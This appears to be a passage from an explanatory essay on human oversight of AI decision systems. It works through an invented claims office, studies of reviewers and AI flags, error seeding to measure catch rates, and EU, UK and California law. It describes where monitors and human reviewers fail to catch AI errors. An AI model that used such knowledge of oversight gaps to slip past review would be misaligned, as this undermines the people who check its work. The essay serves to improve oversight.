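If a score predicts only whether a draft is wrong, a small overpayment counts as much as a wrong refusal. The invented office could rank drafts by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a refusal has a 2% chance of being wrong and a wrong refusal does £2,000 of harm, while a routine payment has a 10% chance of being wrong by £50. The expected harm is £40 for the refusal and £5 for the payment, so reviewers should check the refusal first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

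Harm is often hard to put in pounds, so organisations tend to use broad tiers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes guidance of this kind for AI agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them:

- Autonomous: the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself.
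- Notify: the agent carries out medium-risk actions and an operator knows about them.
- Approve: the agent waits for a person before any high-risk or irreversible action.

AWS also advises enforcing the tiers in software outside the agent, filtering out clear policy violations before a person sees them, and monitoring the length of the approval queue. It says each request should show the reviewer the proposed action, its likely impact and what the agent has done so far. This advice seems sensible, but AWS gives no data to support it, and much of it describes how to use Amazon's own products.

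Tiers don't add reviewer capacity. If the invented office's software drafts 100 refusals a day and a person must approve each one, the reviewers have 200 checks left for everything else, including the random sample. Each new kind of claim that a manager moves into the approval tier out of caution reduces that number. In the middle tier, an operator who gets hundreds of notifications a day may stop reading them.

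When no reviewer is available, AWS recommends passing the request to somebody else or using a safe default. If an agent is about to delete a database, the safe default is to do nothing. A claims office may have no safe default, because doing nothing harms a customer with a flooded kitchen.

### Pointing reviewers to the problem

With only a risk score, a reviewer knows which file to check but still has to search it for errors. An AI can also flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage on a payslip that doesn't match the wage a caseworker entered. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated both kinds of help for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves if their payment errors reach 6% of the money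 they pay out.

The simulation covers 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%.

| Approach | What reviewers do | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores only | Open the riskiest cases and search set parts of each | 25 |
| AI flags only | Check the discrepancies that the AI has flagged | 19 |
| Both | Check flags in the riskiest cases first, then search unflagged cases | 26 |

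Where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. AI flags alone often fell short because an AI can't flag what leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

Much of the cost difference comes from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags point to a real error, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, which makes 7.7 corrections an hour. Searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so a reviewer succeeds only three times an hour even if every part contains an error. Nobody has shown that an AI can flag SNAP errors this well.

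When Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, the combination still took less reviewer time in most places, but the size of its advantage changed a lot. Using risk scores alone took 14 times as much time as the combination if each ordinary search took 20 minutes instead of ten, and 2.8 times as much if ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time. Even scores that identified every case with an error took three times as much, because reviewers had to find the error within the case.

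Flags can also narrow a reviewer's attention too much. In the main simulation, reviewers who had checked a case's flags didn't look for anything else in it, which is part of why the combination failed in the District of Columbia. A version that also let reviewers search the unflagged parts worked in all 27 jurisdictions but usually cost more.

The study was possible only because federal rules require states to audit a random sample of cases, and auditors interview the recipients in that sample again. Those audits supplied both the errors used to train the risk model and those used to test it. An insurer that audited only flagged claims couldn't repeat the study.

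Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested AI flags with human reviewers. A default judgment is a court ruling for the claimant when the defendant doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles gets up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its staff have about four minutes to check each against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 granted requests and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that the court should have awarded less in another 10%.

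In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each after 80 minutes of training. Half of the reviews came from students with an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They gained most where they had to search many pages for a fact. For example, accuracy rose from 86% to 95% and time fell by 30% when they checked whether evidence supported the claimed balance of the debt.

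Many of the gains came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, those without the assistant were right 41% of the time and those with it 57%. Students with the assistant also caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, while unaided students caught 11. Of the eleven defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, students with the assistant caught nine and unaided students caught eight, a difference too small to mean much.

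AI advice helped the students in this study but made the physicians in the heart-sounds trial worse. One reason is that this AI was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, whereas the heart-sounds researchers had deliberately made the advice bad. Another may be that students could check a quoted passage in seconds. Worledge and colleagues had no group that got recommendations without quotations, so the study can't separate these explanations. The students caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some. They also had up to ten minutes per case, and court staff with four minutes might check fewer quotations.

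### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

*Keeping an Eye on AI* counts oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To apply this test, an office needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss, but reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice. If the office seeds the outputs with known errors, it can count how many of those the reviewers miss.

Suppose the invented office plants 50 errors among the flagged drafts over a month and reviewers catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If reviewers also correct 38 natural errors a day in those drafts, then

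errors present ≈ errors corrected ÷ catch rate = 38 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 48,

so about ten escape. At the two ends of the interval, the figure would be 5 or 19. To know the catch rate to within five percentage points either way, the office would need to plant about 250 errors, which would take 25 hours of review. The random sample needs the same correction, because reviewers who catch 80% of errors and find eight in the sample have probably missed two more.

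Fifty planted errors among 6,000 flagged drafts hardly change how common errors are, so they shouldn't make reviewers unusually alert. The office also has to make sure that no customer gets a letter with a planted error. It would be safest to block those letters in the code, whatever the reviewer decides.

The main problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. A likely reason is that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while the real bugs, which were written by an AI, sit in code generated to look right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that planted software bugs can also stand out because they have odd variable names or don't fit the rest of the program.

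The gap was wider for an automated checker of AI-written database queries in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026). It withheld 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI produced by itself, so testing it only on planted errors would have made it look much better than it was. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, which means it could barely tell the AI's real mistakes from its correct work.

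People choosing which errors to plant may also forget about omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Seven errors got past all of them, and he had made all seven by deleting something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

All of these reviewers were machines, so the size of the gap for people is unknown. People probably have one too, since an AI's natural mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of its text. The 80% catch rate in the invented office is therefore probably too high. If reviewers caught 60% of natural errors and made 38 corrections a day, they would miss about 25 errors a day instead of ten.

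The office can make its seeded errors more realistic by reusing natural errors with the names and dates changed. Errors that reviewers missed but an audit or customer complaint later exposed are especially useful. Because somebody eventually found them, though, they may still be easier to catch than errors that nobody ever finds.

### Override rates and review times

Managers usually have numbers that are easier to get, such as how often reviewers override the software. If every draft is either approved or overridden, the approval rate adds no information, because it is just 100% minus the override rate. The table uses invented figures for 300 flagged drafts a day.

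| Situation | Errors in the drafts | Overrides | Override rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 48 | 46 right, 2 wrong | 16% | 2 |
| Confused reviewers | 48 | 24 right, 24 wrong | 16% | 24 |
| Careful reviewers, better software | 24 | 23 right, 1 wrong | 8% | 1 |
| Tired reviewers, original software | 48 | 23 right, 1 wrong | 8% | 25 |

If the override rate fell from 16% to 8%, the manager couldn't tell whether the software had improved or the reviewers had got tired. She would need to seed errors to measure the catch rate, and have some overrides checked again to see how many were wrong.

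Time per item is no better by itself. The law students with the assistant were faster and more accurate, but people also get faster by not checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft. One finds and fixes two wrong figures in 34 minutes, and the other likes the draft and finishes in six. A stopwatch favours the second analyst. Lijo proposes that organisations also count the errors in finished work, using auditors who don't know how it was produced, and then calculate

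break-even cost = minutes saved per item ÷ extra escaped errors per item.

In the invented office, cutting the check from six minutes to 1.5 saves 4.5 minutes a draft and lets through about 25 more errors across the 1,200 drafts. The shorter check therefore saves time overall only if an escaped error wastes less than about 213 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours. A wrong refusal could easily waste more than that, although most of the lost time might be the customer's.

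### The reviewer's job

These methods depend on reviewers being willing to keep checking the AI's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their grades with the AI's, but soon realised they couldn't finish.

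Afterwards, participants said it would be better to focus on the answers that mattered most, such as those where a harsh grade would make a student fail. But some also chose answers because they were easy or fun to check. If an employer doesn't decide how to divide reviewers' time, the reviewers will decide for themselves, and they won't always base the decision on risk.

The layout of the task contributed to the problem. One participant reported going back to old grading habits because the answers looked so much like an ordinary exam. Two groups designed screens with a single button to finish the whole task instead of an accept or reject decision for each test, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to judge every answer. This design could work for sampling, but it wouldn't suit a claims office where a person must approve each refusal.

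A longer study by Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five chats a week. They found this workload manageable but repetitive, and one described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", so reviewing can be boring even without hundreds of approvals a day. The tutors also couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and they weren't sure what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor realised they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as a good thing in another.

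That last complaint results from poor design before review begins. Reviewers can't be consistent without shared written criteria, and an office that plants errors can't fairly measure what share of them reviewers catch if the reviewers disagree about what an error is.

In week nine, the researchers changed the tutors' screens and used their comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which chats to review, and a page for sharing odd ones gave them some sense of community, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can remove those doubts if reviewers' corrections have no visible effect. Both studies were small and relied on people's accounts of how the work felt, so they can't show whether happier reviewers catch more errors.

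A filter like the tutors' would also bias a random sample, because reviewers would pick the interesting drafts. The invented office could assign the sample and the high-risk drafts, and let reviewers choose the order. It could also have reviewers take turns auditing the sample and revising the criteria. A reviewer who had reported that the software subtracted the excess twice could then help write the rule that prevents this, and see the error disappear from the next month's sample.

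## What law requires and who is held responsible

An organisation isn't always free to choose between the two designs, because some laws require a person to be involved in the decision. Depending on the law, that person may have to approve an output before it takes effect, be able to step in, or get involved only when somebody objects. None of the laws below sets a minimum time per review, although the invented claims office runs out of time before anything else.

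### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for safety in certain regulated products, and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. An insurance office that handles claims for burst pipes would probably fall outside the category, because the annex's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

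Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether this awareness helps them catch errors.

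None of this creates a general duty to review every output. A system that acts by default could comply if people can watch it and intervene, and if that oversight is enough for the risks involved. Article 14 also requires some judgement in advance, since the provider must identify the oversight measures before selling the system.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the fields where such systems matter most.

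The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties explicitly cover expertise and authority, but they cover time for review only if "support" includes it. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources, so it isn't obvious that a firm would breach Article 26 by giving a well-trained reviewer 240 files a day.

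Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the start date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the compliance problems that led to the changes partly to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. It also softens a separate duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

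The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. They aren't binding, and they leave the requirements themselves, including how to carry out oversight, to later guidelines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer to a high-risk system doesn't exempt it from the rules, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

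### When a decision counts as automated

Under data protection law, by contrast, adding a reviewer can change which rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

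Article 22 therefore allows an insurer, under certain conditions, to send letters that nobody has read. It also gives the insurer a reason to add a reviewer, since a decision that a person has approved may no longer be "solely" automated, in which case the customer loses these rights. *Humans in the Loop* lists regulatory arbitrage (arranging things to escape a rule) among the ways law encourages organisations to put a person in the loop.

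European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token sign-off doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a reviewer who approves all her drafts unread would not meet the standard.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the bank couldn't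 explain how the agency had calculated the score.

The judgment makes it harder to rely on a person who merely passes on a machine's decision. It sets no threshold for how strongly that person may draw on the machine's output, and agreement rates won't settle the matter, since careful reviewers also approve most drafts. The case also involved two organisations, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies when an insurer's employee follows the insurer's own software.

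The UK has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Act allows most significant decisions to be automated, as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

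In guidance it revised in 2023, before the Act, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that for review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. This is close to the EU regulators' test.

Judgement that people exercised before a decision doesn't seem to satisfy either test. The lawyer who helped write the invented office's rules in March isn't involved in "the taking of" a decision about a pipe that bursts in October. UK law therefore permits human-before-the-loop design for most decisions, but it treats the resulting decisions as automated, however much thought went into the rules. The office would still need people available to hear objections.

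### A doctor for every denial

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires human review before a health insurer using AI, algorithms or other software can deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

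SB 1120 also bars the software from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and requires the insurer to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically. The law therefore combines the two designs, much like the invented office's rule that software may never refuse a claim because of an exclusion.

Reviewing only refusals takes far less time than reviewing everything. If the invented office refused 100 claims a day, its five reviewers would spend a third of their time on them. They would miss payments that are too low, but a customer whose claim is refused usually has more to lose than one who is underpaid.

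SB 1120 is stricter than the other laws about who reviews and what they consider. It requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, which she could hardly do in 1.2 seconds, the average time per denial alleged in the dispute over Cigna. But it doesn't require the insurer to record how long she took, so a regulator would have to look for evidence of a rushed review.

### What the European supervisor thinks reviewers need

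The EDPS's September 2025 paper on human oversight gives more practical detail than these laws, but offers no legal interpretation. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to reduce the risks to the people affected.

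In one of its examples, Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer could provide an override button and still fail most of the other conditions.

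The supervisor's example of unfitting intentions is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid welfare by comparing tax records with the income people had reported. According to the paper, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because targets rewarded the number issued. A study of 1,400 professionals by the European Commission's research centre suggests that less explicit incentives can also weaken oversight. People making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

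The supervisor wants employers to give staff enough time for each kind of decision, show them examples of the system failing and protect those who override it. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, it says the employer should presume that the system is acting by itself and oversee it accordingly. It accepts that large organisations may have to review samples, but warns that people whose cases fall outside the sample may have no immediate way to get a mistake corrected. If the invented office left 900 letters a day unread, it would need a complaints process that customers can find and use.

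Neither the laws nor the paper gives a figure for how much time is enough. But the paper calls for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors, which would make it easier to enforce a requirement such as "effective" oversight.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Better conditions may not be enough if most people cannot do the task, as Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". In his view, all three approaches rely on people to do things that the available evidence suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong.

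He then argues that the mandates not only fail to help but also do harm. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, so the agency doesn't have to deal with the algorithm's faults. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

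Green proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with oversight by institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

In the invented office, this would mean testing the five reviewers on the full 1,200 drafts a day before launch. If the catch curve assumed earlier holds, they would miss about 28 of the 60 errors, and the promise that a person checks every letter would be much less reassuring. The office would have to hire more people, automate less or abandon the plan.

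Green is right that a mandate should not count as evidence that oversight works. The experiments with wrong AI advice support his doubts about reviewers, but they don't show that people always fail. For example, the law students who checked default judgments did better with an AI that quoted the file. His proposal allows for this, because an agency could adopt a form of review that had passed a test. The proposal also needs a fair comparison, since officials working without an algorithm make mistakes too.

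A harder problem is that the people who approve these plans are also reviewers. A committee with 40 long justifications to read before a meeting also lacks time and expertise, and might approve them as routinely as a tired adjuster approves letters. It is at least easier to justify spending hours on a decision about a system than on one about a single letter. The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion to Green's, warning that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. It wants institutions to evaluate and approve systems before deployment.

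### Reasons to keep a person on the case

Catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* distinguishes nine roles a person may fill and argues that regulators should say which one they mean. The table applies the roles to the invented office. The last column is a rough judgement about whether people could fill each role by setting rules beforehand.

| Role | What the person is there for | Could rules set in advance do it? |
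| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | To fix errors, bias and decisions that don't fit the situation | For faults that somebody foresaw |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | Partly, through automatic stops |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | For the rule, but less well for the case |
| Dignitary | To respect the dignity of the customer | Hardly |
| Accountability | To answer for the result | Yes, if somebody signs for the rules |
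| Stand-in | To represent human values, or show that something has been done | Partly |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Yes, through a built-in delay |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | No |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | Partly, through clear letters and forms |

A reviewer can succeed at one role and fail at another. The office should measure her catch rate if it employs her to catch errors. But when her role is to give customers someone to talk to, for example after a kitchen flood, she needs time to listen, and the office can learn very little from her catch rate about how well she does it.

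Contestability and dignity are two of the reasons for individual review that hold up fairly well against Green's criticism. A customer who thinks the software has misread her plumber's report needs somebody who can reopen the file and change the result. A well-tested rule doesn't help her if it has been misapplied. Many people would also object to losing a benefit or a job without any person having considered their situation, even if the software was right.

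The third is attention to the particular case. Suppose a customer didn't report a leak for two months because she was in hospital, and the policy requires prompt notice. The rule-writers may not have thought of this. An adjuster can see that she had a good reason for the delay and ask whether the rule should have an exception. But this makes decisions less consistent, since another adjuster might have refused the claim.

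These reasons mostly support a right to reach a person with the power to change the decision, which is roughly what Article 22 and the UK Act provide for automated decisions. They don't require a person to read every output. If deciding a claim afresh takes 40 minutes, the invented office's five reviewers, doing nothing else, could reconsider 45 claims a day, or nearly 4% of all decisions.

Relying on objections is risky because many people won't make them, especially if they are ill or busy. If only one in ten customers with a wrong letter objected, 54 of the 60 daily errors would stand. That is a good reason to follow California in requiring a person to review the most harmful decisions before they take effect, and to leave only the rest to objections and sampling.

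### Who takes the blame

The person who fills the accountability role risks being blamed for failures in an automated system that they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's comparison, quoted by the EDPS, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

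In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a programme on her phone and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed a job that required her to stay alert for hours while the car did the driving, which people are bad at.

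In the invented office, rushed reviewers miss 28 wrong letters a day, between five and six per reviewer, and each letter has a reviewer's name on it. An investigator who looks at only one letter will find that the reviewer didn't open the plumber's report. She would need to look at the whole day's work to see that nobody could have opened every report, and that a manager decided how many reviewers to employ.

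The supervisor recommends this second kind of investigation. After a missed alert, investigators would ask why the controller had so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. This doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time, information and authority to catch an error but didn't try.

Responsibility is in some ways easier to trace when people made the decisive judgement beforehand, in the rules. For example, all the underpayments caused by the old excess can be traced to one line in the invented office's rules. The customers' claims for the missing money are also simple, because the insurer owes them what the policy promises, whoever made the mistake. Elish's concept matters more for discipline, reputation and criminal charges than for deciding who pays the customer.

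But blame can also fall on the wrong person earlier in the process. A junior employee may have copied the number, while the manager decided to launch without having anyone check the rules against the policy documents. The vendor may have changed the model without telling the office. Amazon holds the employee who deploys an agent responsible, which has a similar weakness if she can't see how the model works or refuse to use it.

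The European Commission notes that, under the AI Act, a deployer can take on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An insurer that adapted a general chatbot to price life insurance could become responsible for the system's design, including the means of overseeing it.

Within an organisation, it would help to record who approved each rule, what tests they had seen and who could have stopped the launch. Some failures will still be nobody's fault, because no reasonable team would have foreseen them. For those, it matters whether somebody was watching the results and could act on them. Recording a name isn't enough, since a rule-writer who can't delay the launch or ask for more tests has little more control than a reviewer with 240 files to approve.
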